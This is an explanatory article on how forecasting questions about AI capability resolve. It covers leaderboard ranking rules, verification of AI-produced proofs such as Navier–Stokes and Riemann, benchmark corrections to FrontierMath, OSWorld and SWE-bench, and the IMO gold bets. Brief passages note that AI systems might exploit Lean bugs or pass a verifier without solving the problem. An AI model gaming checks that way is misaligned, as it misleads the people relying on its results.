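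Polymarket's older questions of this type used the score, but these two use the rank. If models share a rank, the score breaks the tie, including any unrounded digits. If the scores are also identical, the company that comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI.

Using rank instead of score makes little difference here. Suppose a leaderboard puts a model in first place unless another model is clearly better, allowing for the margin of error. Model A has 1,500 points, give or take 5. Model B has 1,492, give or take 2, and Model C has 1,490, give or take 8. B's range lies below A's, so B ranks second. C's range overlaps with A's, so C shares first place with A despite having fewer points than B. The score then breaks the tie, so A comes first, as it would have on score alone.

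Under this method, the model with the highest score always shares first place, because no other model can be clearly better. The same model therefore wins whether a question uses the score alone or the rank with the score as a tie-break. But the order below first place can change. In a question about the second-best model, B would win by score and C by rank. If a question broke ties alphabetically instead of by score, C's company could take first place.

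These rules leave the resolver very little to decide, which is a major advantage in a market with 7,380 traders. But "best" then means only that a model's answers won votes on one website at noon on one day, so a trader who correctly identifies the most capable model may still lose the bet.

### How to check a solution nobody had before

On an ordinary benchmark, the grader compares an answer with a known solution. An open problem has none, so someone has to assess the answer itself.

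FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's separate collection of unsolved problems, includes only problems for which a program can do most of the checking. The system usually has to produce a mathematical object that is very hard to find but easy to check, such as whole numbers that satisfy an equation. Each problem has its own checking program, called a verifier. When a verifier accepts an answer, Epoch AI records this on the problem's page, but it updates its main chart only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution. If the verifier accepts an answer on 30 December and the mathematician confirms it on 4 January, a question about the earlier year could resolve Yes based on the problem's page but No based on the chart.

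The second check matters because some verifiers accept strong evidence in place of a proof. For example, mathematicians believe that nobody can factor certain large integers within a set time without a general breakthrough. A system that does this has probably found something important, but its success doesn't prove a general result. A developer might also find an answer that passes the verifier without solving the problem. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the collection launched in July 2026. Access would let a developer test any number of answers privately before submitting one, though it can't reveal a solution that nobody has.

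A verifier program can check an object that someone proposes, but it usually can't check a claim that no such object exists. For those claims, Epoch waits until mathematicians accept a proof. Such claims could be fairly common, since Epoch roughly guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the form a verifier can check.

A formal proof in Lean can cover much more of mathematics, including claims that something doesn't exist, and nobody has to read the whole proof to trust its logic. But as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains, Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement correctly expresses the intended problem.

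Requiring Lean can also delay correct results. Epoch chose not to use it for the open problems, partly because some are hard to express in Lean. Epoch also wanted to test mathematical ability separately from the ability to write formal proofs, and it worried that AI systems might exploit bugs in Lean, which is still maturing.

When a journal accepts a paper, expert referees have usually judged whether it addresses the right problem and whether its argument works. They can miss mistakes, and checking a long proof may take them years. A question that requires a published paper may therefore resolve No even if the proof is correct, because the referees haven't finished checking it.

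The Clay Mathematics Institute sets a stricter standard for its Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions it chose in 2000, and offers $1 million for each. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution normally has to appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. The institute judges acceptance from signs such as articles by independent researchers, conferences and awards. If it decides to look more closely, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, before making a final decision.

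This process should let through very few wrong proofs, but it works poorly for a question with a deadline. The institute doesn't have to explain its decisions, and it can reconsider a refusal after two more years if new information appears. If a question requires the prize itself, a resolution of No may mean that the proof is wrong or only that the institute hasn't finished.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

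In September 2026, one claim tested all these standards. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium Prize problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it doesn't, because a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

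A resolver who accepts a developer's announcement could have resolved a question as Yes that day. One who needs a credible report could cite Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI also released the Lean code, which anyone can run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, this means nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. That is true of the code's logic, but running the code doesn't show whether OpenAI solved the intended problem or whether the written paper is correct.

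The doubt about the problem concerns an outside force. The Clay Institute's official description lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. A and B are versions of the claim that solutions stay smooth, while C and D are versions of the claim that they can break down. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* explains that two of the four allow a force to push the fluid if the force is smooth and fades at a distance. OpenAI proved C and D with such a force. Most mathematicians study a fluid with no force acting on it, and Scientific American reports that some may see the result as a loophole, even though it solves the problem as written.

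This objection is weaker under the institute's rules than it might seem. For most of the Millennium problems, if a counterexample leaves the problem open in a modified form, the institute can give a small award instead of the $1 million. But for Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, an answer in either direction goes through the standard evaluation. C should therefore be enough under the rules as written, though the institute has sole discretion to interpret or change them.

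A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge raised the doubt about the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code and finds that the two don't match. The code often has stronger conditions than the written proof on how quickly certain functions can change. Hansen's team gives Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result, as an example. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had used for the formalisation, its answer was also that the translation of the lemma was unfaithful.

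If the Lean version of a lemma assumes more than the written version, the written version could still be wrong even after a successful check in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A question that accepts a formal proof could therefore resolve Yes despite the mismatch. If the criteria require a peer-reviewed paper, the referees would have to check the written argument separately or ask for a new one that follows the code.

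The Clay Mathematics Institute has not declared the Navier-Stokes problem solved. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), from 11 September, described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from 4 December, still referred to "claims" of a solution. The institute acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but defended their underlying principles of correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

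OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize. This may make little difference, because nobody can submit a solution to the institute. It matters more whether OpenAI publishes the proof in a suitable journal. The institute can relax its conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that the solution is probably correct, but the two-year wait would still apply. Unless the institute changes its rules, it can't award a prize for the proof before late 2028.

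### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize problem?

Manifold has several questions about AI and the Millennium Prize problems. Whoever resolves them has to consider both whether the proof is correct and how much of the work the AI did. A second proof from 2026 makes this harder.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and its formal version is about 17 million lines long. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, certified the statement and the proof the next day. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.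 Separate programs then checked the proof.

The outside check was therefore unusually strong, but the AI didn't work alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps.

Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires the AI to produce the complete logical argument by itself. People may prompt the model but can't add new mathematical insights. Alpöge's choice of approach probably breaks this rule. On Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, a trader asked whether a human solution with significant help from AI would count. It shouldn't count under the same autonomy rule.

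There is a stronger case that the Navier–Stokes proof was produced autonomously. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes after some had solved a related problem about fluids without friction. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect insights from each group and pass them on. If the insights all came from the agents, the proof seems to satisfy the rule. But this account comes from OpenAI, and mathematics referees normally check whether a proof is correct, not who thought of it.

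The question's rules on evidence cause more trouble. They require either a peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission". The Clay Institute (CMI) doesn't accept submissions, so only a peer-reviewed paper can meet the requirement, unless the resolver treats a prize as an accepted submission.

Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* resolves to the year in which "the qualifying peer-reviewed paper is first made public". OpenAI published its paper in 2026. If a journal accepts it in 2027, traders could argue for either 2026, when the paper became public, or 2027, when it passed peer review. The case for 2027 seems better, especially if the authors have to rewrite the proof to match the Lean code. The question also omits prompting from its list of things people may do. Read literally, that could disqualify OpenAI's agents, though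 the question's author almost certainly didn't mean to exclude every system that needs instructions.

Other questions are much easier to satisfy. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* doesn't require recognition from the Clay Institute. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, though a quarter of the experts put it below 30% and another quarter above 81%. Alpöge's role doesn't rule out a yes under the panel's wording, because Claude clearly gave substantial assistance.

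The table shows how the two proofs stood under different requirements in early December 2026.

| Requirement | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Alpöge and Claude's Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Credible reports that AI solved the problem | met, if a solution with an outside force counts | met, if joint work counts |
| Formal proof of the right statement | probably met | met, according to two Lean organisations |
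| Peer-reviewed paper, with no human insight | not yet met | not yet met, and human insight probably rules it out |
| AI solved the problem or substantially assisted | probably met | met |
| Clay Institute prize | not before late 2028 | not before late 2028 |

A correct proof can also fail to qualify because it solves only part of the problem. In October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed the result on 10 November. They checked that the Lean code addresses the right problem, but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The result establishes that the theory exists mathematically, which is the first half of the Millennium problem, but leaves open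 whether the theory predicts no massless particles. Manifold's question about 2030 requires a proof that "fully resolves" a problem, so this one wouldn't qualify even though the physicists confirmed it.

The objection about the outside force in Navier–Stokes may also disappear. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper, written with help from AI, claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside their team had yet checked it, and the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't released. If the proof holds up, it would settle the version of the problem that most mathematicians study, but resolvers would again have to decide how much of the work was the AI's.

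## What if the benchmark changes after the question opens?

Even a verified score can be hard to use if the benchmark has changed since people made their forecasts. The operator may correct faulty problems or keep replacing tasks. Developers may lose confidence in the test and stop using it, or a company may redefine the scale it uses to rate its own models. The resolver then has to decide whether the new version still measures what people were forecasting.

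### What was wrong with FrontierMath?

When Epoch AI first re-reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems, it found errors in about 1 in 20. According to an account of Epoch AI's technical report, a second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. The rate of wrong answers, two in 35, is close to 1 in 20, but a missing assumption can also spoil a problem.

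The true error rate was much higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. After a human review, it released a corrected version (v2) on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and five removed problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. That makes 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

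Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary on the correction, mentions lost minus signs, off-by-one answers, and checking programs that didn't match a correct solution. It gives no source for this list, so it is unclear how common each kind was.

A system loses a point when it solves a problem whose answer key is wrong, and it can gain one without solving the problem if the answer is too easy to guess. The models ranked in a similar order on the corrected version, but they all scored higher, so the errors seem to have lowered scores more than they raised them.

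Correcting a benchmark could raise scores a lot. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician had solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (48%) in May. The commentary reports a score of 75.6% on the corrected set, which matches 31 of 41. If Epoch had only removed seven problems that the system had failed, the score would have risen to 56%, so the rest of the gain must come from the corrected problems or from differences between runs.

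### How wrong answer keys limit a score

Traders had worried about errors long before the correction. Bayesian, who wrote Manifold's question about a score above 85% before 2027, mentioned a reported error rate of 10% in the comments. Another trader, who knew of no audit, asked where this figure came from, and a third cited Epoch's estimate of about 5%. On Metaculus, the key factors listed against a score of 85% before 2026 included a probable error rate of 10%.

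If 10% of the answer keys are wrong, and a system loses the point whenever it solves one of those problems correctly, its score can't exceed 90%. To score 85%, it has to solve 94.4% (85/90) of the problems with correct keys. More generally, if a share e of the keys is wrong, a system has to solve a share T / (1 − e) of the problems with correct keys to reach a threshold T.

| Wrong answer keys | Highest possible score | Sound problems needed for 80% | For 85% | For 90% |
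|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 5% | 95% | 84.2% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 100% |
| 15% | 85% | 94.1% | 100% | impossible |
| 25% | 75% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Bayesian concluded that 85% was a much harder target than it looked and decided to open another market that would better represent solving 85% of the solvable problems. With a 10% error rate, the threshold would be 76.5%.

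Epoch's corrections and removals affected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 43%. If the errors had made it impossible to get credit for any of those 128 problems, the highest possible score would have been 57%. The real limit was probably higher, because a system can sometimes guess the intended meaning of an incomplete problem or make the same mistake as its author.

The errors in the answer keys also made the models look weaker than they were. One trader on Manifold took Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of repeated runs to mean that current architectures would hit "a fundamental wall around 70%", and bought No. Those errors probably accounted for part of the apparent limit.

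### Do the corrected problems count?

On 19 April 2026, before the correction, traders on Manifold's 85% question gave Yes a 35% chance. Bayesian's easier version, *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, also on Manifold, stood at 45% that day. Both questions count only the original benchmark. In February 2026, Bayesian clarified that for the 80% question this means Tiers 1 to 3, because Tier 4 didn't exist when the market opened. The same reasoning applies to the 85% question.

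GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 therefore can't resolve either question. But two earlier models had already scored above 85% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% with Epoch's standard scaffold, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI reported 89% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the corrected problems count, both questions should resolve Yes.

It isn't obvious that scores on the corrected benchmark count. The trader Eric Neyman had suggested using the original benchmark "modulo small tweaks/corrections", and Bayesian replied that only the original counts but didn't mention corrections. A trader holding No could argue that changing 43% of the problems is more than a small tweak. Some traders may also have bought No because they expected errors to keep scores down, and they would lose their bets because Epoch fixed those errors.

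The case for Yes still seems stronger. Bayesian's rule excludes new tiers and new problems, and correcting a minus sign hardly makes a problem new. Epoch AI now reports its results on the corrected set, so a strict reading would make the questions depend on scores that nobody may ever produce. Epoch keeps a separate page for the old version, but outsiders can't run new models on its private problems.

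For Fable 5, it does not matter whether Epoch raised the scores by deleting hard problems. Its 87% corresponds to 248 of the 285 private problems in the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. If the five removed problems counted as failures, it would still have 248 out of 290, or 85.5%.

The choice of tiers matters more when the threshold is 90%, as in Polymarket's question about FrontierMath before 2027. GPT-5.6 Sol's 89% on Tiers 1 to 3 is just too low, while Astra's Tier 4 score is easily high enough. A system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would very likely exceed 90% on the easier ones, but if a question specifies Tiers 1 to 3, its resolver needs an actual score on those tiers.

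The AI Digest's 2026 survey set a rule in advance for corrections to a benchmark. According to Manifold's copy of the survey's Tier 4 question, an updated version replaces the old one if it has "comparable difficulty". Under that rule, Astra's 97.6% falls in the top band, 90% or more. The cost limit probably won't disqualify the score, since these problems can take professional mathematicians days or weeks.

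In a copy from 9 May 2026, traders gave that band a 4% chance. Two days later, Epoch announced that about a third of the problems seemed to have fatal errors. Anyone who had extrapolated the top score from the old version was now predicting a different quantity. The AI co-mathematician's score moved up three bands, from 40–50% to 70–80%, without any new model coming out.

Correcting a wrong answer key makes a problem easier to score on, but it doesn't change the mathematics required. If difficulty means the mathematics required, a trader who had bet on a lower band seems wrong to object that the corrected set is easier and therefore not comparable. Removing seven problems gives the trader a better objection, because it changes the band here. If Astra solved 40 of the 41 remaining private problems and the seven removed ones counted as failures, its score would be 83.3%, which is in the band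 below. But the survey's rule uses the updated set, so a resolver who accepts that set as comparable has no reason to count the removed problems.

For Manifold's question about 85% before 2028, a different author would have to decide both whether the correction matters and whether Tier 4 counts.

### OSWorld's changing tasks

FrontierMath changed mostly in one large update, so a resolver can at least separate scores from before and after it. Scores on OSWorld, the test of computer use, are harder to separate because its maintainers update it continuously. Greg Burnham, quoted in Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey, says a major update in July changed most of the tasks. Since then, the maintainers have updated another 10% of the task instructions.

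About 10% of the tasks, or about 36 of the 361 that Epoch counts, also use live data from the web. If a website changes its layout or removes a page, a task may become impossible, or its correct answer may change, even though nobody has edited the benchmark. If half of those tasks stopped working, an unchanged system's score could fall by five points.

People who answered the survey around the end of 2024 were forecasting a score on tasks that had mostly changed by the time the question resolved. Their median forecast was 60%. Epoch first reported a final score of 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%.

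That revision would decide a question about whether AI had reached human level on OSWorld. The survey's human baseline is 72.4%, from computer science students who completed 267 of 369 tasks. The first figure is six points below this baseline, and the revised one is above it by 0.2 points, or less than one task. But the students worked on the older tasks, so neither comparison is reliable. If the update made the tasks clearer, people would probably score higher on them too.

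Binksmith and colleagues tied the survey's Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 version because Cybench's operators might replace tasks to keep up with new developments in cybersecurity. Fixing the version works well when anyone can download and run the tasks. For OSWorld, it would keep the instructions the same, but the live websites could still change unless someone also saved copies of the pages.

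### A forecast that relied on SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also lose its value while its problems remain available. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems in the 2025 survey, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The company examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

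By that count, about 82 problems have faulty tests, which is 16.4% of the benchmark even if all the problems outside the audit are sound. If a system's correct fixes failed the tests for all 82, its score couldn't exceed 83.6%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

This could explain why scores hadn't come closer to 90%, which had puzzled Epoch AI in its review. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems were to blame, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and different models had between them solved 87% of the problems. The audit makes faulty tests a more likely explanation. Some of the solved problems could still have faulty tests, since a test that rejects one correct fix may accept another, and a model that remembers the original fix from its training data could also pass.

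Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, gave an 85% probability that a frontier AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2026. They published this forecast less than two months before OpenAI's audit, and their wording includes no rule for what should happen if the benchmark is no longer trusted.

The audit alone isn't a good reason to annul such a question, because people can still run the test and report a score. But it makes either outcome harder to interpret. A score over 90% means at least 451 correct answers out of 500, so a system would need to pass at least 33 of the 82 problems with faulty tests, and it might do that partly by remembering the original fixes. If developers stopped publishing scores, the forecast could fail even though their systems had become much better at coding.

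### A Turing test without a prize

Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. One requirement is that the system reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a program from a person. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for conversational programs, last held in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver prize.

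If the criteria required a system to win the prize, the question could no longer resolve Yes unless someone revived the contest. The phrase "of the type that would win" avoids this problem, because another organisation could run a similar test. But the resolver then has to decide how long the conversations should last, how expert the judges should be and how many of them the system must fool. A system might pass a five-minute test with members of the public but fail a two-hour one with specialists.

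Later changes to tests are less likely to affect the question's other requirements. The system must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to. The same score on a comparable test also counts if people score at least 90% on that test, so the resolver can use a substitute if the named test disappears. The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, so later changes to the exam don't affect this requirement.

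The last requirement is to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play. The game doesn't change, but someone has to test a modern system on it. A single system has to meet all four requirements, so the question can stay open for years if nobody runs one of the tests.

### OpenAI's new risk levels

OpenAI made a bigger change to its risk ratings in April 2025, when it replaced the scale used in the AI Digest survey. Its original framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI's reported rating in each area, before accounting for safety measures, would rise by the end of 2025. The new framework tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

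| Risk area | Rating needed for Yes | Median forecast | Organisers' view in May 2025 | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | medium | 60% | already Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy | medium | 65% | already Yes | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | high | 30% | will be ambiguous | Yes |
| Persuasion | high | 40% | will be ambiguous | N/A |

Two of the questions could still be resolved because OpenAI had reported the necessary ratings before it changed the framework. Its research tool Deep Research had reached medium for cybersecurity, and o3-mini had reached medium for autonomy. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the other two to resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked chemical and biological risks differently and had removed persuasion from the framework.

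The organisers left the persuasion question without an outcome but resolved the chemical and biological question as Yes. Epoch AI says in its review that this is because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the bar in the old framework. A model could qualify as high either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Epoch bases its judgement on the second criterion.

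This is a sensible way to apply the old question to the new framework. OpenAI had written in its report on Deep Research that helping novices create known biological threats would cross its high threshold. A biological threat was enough under the old definition, so a model that gives this help meets that definition even if nobody has tested it on nuclear weapons. A No would have been harder to justify, because a model could be safe in biology and chemistry but still dangerous in an area the new framework doesn't track.

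The argument for Yes is weaker, however, because the question required OpenAI to report a high rating, and a model can meet the definition without the company saying so. A strict resolver would have needed a high rating from OpenAI under the new framework, and then had to decide whether it was equivalent to a high rating under the old one. This comparison wasn't possible for persuasion, which had no new rating.

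The decision also affected how good the forecasts looked. The median respondent gave the chemical and biological question a 30% chance, and Epoch's review treats this as a clear underestimate of how much AI could help non-experts. If the organisers had kept to their view from May, they would not have scored that forecast, and the median respondent would have been on the right side of 50% on both remaining questions.

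The survey's revenue question ran into a similar problem. It asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the organisers chose because they were AI-only companies. Then xAI acquired the social network X, which earns money from things other than AI. Binksmith and colleagues decided to estimate xAI's AI-related revenue and leave out the rest. This stays close to what people were forecasting, but part of the final figure depends on the organisers' estimate.

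## How did questions about AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad resolve?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six new problems every year, so forecasters don't have to worry that someone will revise the test after they make their forecasts. Contestants are secondary-school students, who get 4.5 hours for three problems on each of two days and may use only pen and paper. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The score needed for a gold medal varies from year to year, and in 2025 it was 35, the equivalent of five perfect solutions.

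In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had scored exactly 35 points. Several forecasting questions had asked whether an AI would win gold that year. Some on Manifold resolved Yes, but on Polymarket the price of a Yes share fell to a tenth of a cent.

### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, published competing forecasts of when AI would reach gold at the Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would get gold on at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, counting only AIs built before that year's contest. Yudkowsky thought the chance was at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6 in most cases.

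Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit". Someone who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight, because his probability was twice as high. If no AI won, the same calculation would favour Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 10%.

Christiano took his definition of success from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal to build an AI that wins gold under contest conditions. The challenge uses formal proofs in Lean and gives no partial credit. It also requires the developer to open-source the system before the first day of the contest, so that outsiders can check that it hasn't seen the problems. Yudkowsky called the open-source requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because a company could have a system good enough for gold and choose not to release it. He restated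 his forecast as a probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

This removed the open-source condition but left the two men with different deadlines. If a company had built a system in October 2025 that solved five of that July's problems, Yudkowsky could have claimed that the capability existed by the end of the year. Christiano's forecast would still have been right, because nobody had built the system before the contest. Christiano later said he would have given Yudkowsky's version a probability of about 10%.

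Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* resolves Yes if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. The market's author, Austin, confirmed that it would resolve Yes even if the two disagreed, though he would first give them time to agree. The rule favours Yes because only one of them has to read the result generously.

The loose wording led to a dispute in early 2025. A trader called AdamK suggested testing OpenAI's new o3-mini on the 2024 problems, and argued that a gold score should count if the model hadn't seen them. Eric Neyman replied that o3-mini didn't exist before the 2024 contest, so it couldn't meet the condition that the AI be "built before the IMO". Christiano settled the matter by saying he would judge only on the 2025 Olympiad.

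By then, the market's cash-prize version had closed, resolving N/A on 9 December 2024, seven months before the contest. When a trader asked why, Manifold replied that the criteria weren't good enough for a market with real prizes, and that it had converted the question "in haste". The mana version stayed open with the same criteria.

### When would Christiano concede?

Christiano eventually wrote detailed rules in a comment on the Manifold market. He would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. The proofs could be formal or in ordinary language. The system could write many candidates, but it had to choose one to submit for each problem. Christiano expected companies to mark their own answers and would accept any marks that looked defensible. If the marking was seriously in doubt, he would resolve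 the market to his own probability that the answers deserved gold.

For a system to count as "built", its software and computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen the settings for the attempt. This stopped a company from preparing a hundred systems and reporting whichever one won gold. A company also couldn't make a hundred attempts of 4.5 hours each and report the best. However, one system could divide its computers among a hundred approaches, as long as it chose between them automatically. A hundred companies could also make one attempt each, and a single success would decide the bet.

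The system had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. Some developers report times only for the problems their system solved, so Christiano explained how he would estimate the time spent on the others. Suppose a system solves problem 4 almost instantly, solves another of that day's problems in two hours, and fails on the third. Christiano would assume that it split its 4.5 hours equally between the two harder problems, so the two-hour solution counts because it is within the 2.25 hours for each. A three-hour solution wouldn't count unless the system had an explicit rule for dividing its time differently.

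Christiano couldn't check whether a company had adjusted its system after seeing the problems. He decided to give the company the benefit of the doubt if it made its attempt within a week of the contest, and to be more suspicious of later attempts.

### DeepMind's silver-level result in 2024

Some of these rules address difficulties that arose a year earlier. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of that year's six problems. Their 28 points matched a silver medal, so the result couldn't settle a question about gold. But after it, traders had to consider what they would have done if the score had been slightly higher.

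One difficulty was that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Problem 6 asked for the smallest number with a certain property, and the Lean statement AlphaProof proved already contained the answer, 2. A commenter on Manifold concluded that the people translating the problem had done a substantial part of the work. But according to one of the mathematicians who assessed the solutions, AlphaProof had found the answer itself. It generated several hundred guesses, eliminated many with simple counterexamples and then tried to prove the few that remained. Christiano's rules would allow this, because they let people translate a problem as long as the translation wouldn't help a human contestant, and they require the AI to find any answer the problem asks for.

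The time limit was a bigger obstacle, because AlphaProof had taken up to three days to find a proof. Floris van Doorn had to rule on this for his Manifold question, *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?* The AI's 28 points were more than enough for bronze, and his question description set no time limit. He proposed resolving 2024 as No because three days gave the AI an unfair advantage over the students, and he invited objections before making the decision final.

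The best objection is that running time depends on how many computers a company uses. If the search divides perfectly among them, 16 times as much hardware would cut 72 hours to 4.5. Van Doorn accepted that a larger cluster might have finished in time, but he was sure that DeepMind had already used a lot of computing power and would have liked to say that it had met the limit. His decision seems sensible, since nobody had shown that the search would speed up in proportion to the hardware. Still, traders who bought Yes could not have known from the original description that three days would be too long.

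### What did OpenAI and Google DeepMind do in 2025?

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July 2025, shortly after the closing ceremony. An experimental reasoning model had solved problems 1 to 5 and produced no solution to problem 6. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, working in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. OpenAI arranged the marking itself and published the proofs.

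Google DeepMind announced its result the following Monday. Its system, a version of Gemini Deep Think, solved the same five problems for the same score (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It also worked within the time limit and in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems this time. The IMO's coordinators marked the proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points.

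Google had given the system a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on solving Olympiad problems. Christiano's rules don't forbid this. Contestants prepare in much the same way, and advice written before the contest can't reveal how to solve a new problem.

The official marking made Google's score more trustworthy than OpenAI's, but it covered only the proofs. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". The IMO couldn't confirm how much compute the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether the results were reproducible. So for both systems, a resolver applying a 4.5-hour limit or a ban on human help had to rely on the company's word.

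*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on why such details matter. Tao compared the AI systems to a team of students whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give them several days per problem, let them work together, or submit only the best of their six solutions. If none of the solutions is good enough, the leader might withdraw the team without telling anyone. Tao thought that students who normally struggle to win bronze might reliably reach gold under some of these formats. He declined to comment on any self-reported result if the company hadn't disclosed its methods before the contest.

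Mowshowitz agreed that these details matter for comparing AIs, but thought they made little difference to the overall achievement. He believed almost all students would score zero even with most of these advantages.

The details of an AI's attempt affect how a forecasting question resolves only if the question's rules forbid them. Christiano's rules exclude extra days and hints about the new problems, but they allow a system to work on many ideas in parallel and choose its best proof. They also don't account for companies that fail and don't report it. Ignoring these failures is reasonable for a question about whether any AI can win gold, but it would be a serious flaw in one about how often AI systems succeed.

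### How did the questions resolve?

The table compares four questions that covered the 2025 contest. For the bet market, the conditions are those that Christiano said he would apply.

| | Bet market (Manifold) | jack's market (Manifold) | Van Doorn's market (Manifold) | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medal | gold | gold | bronze or higher | gold |
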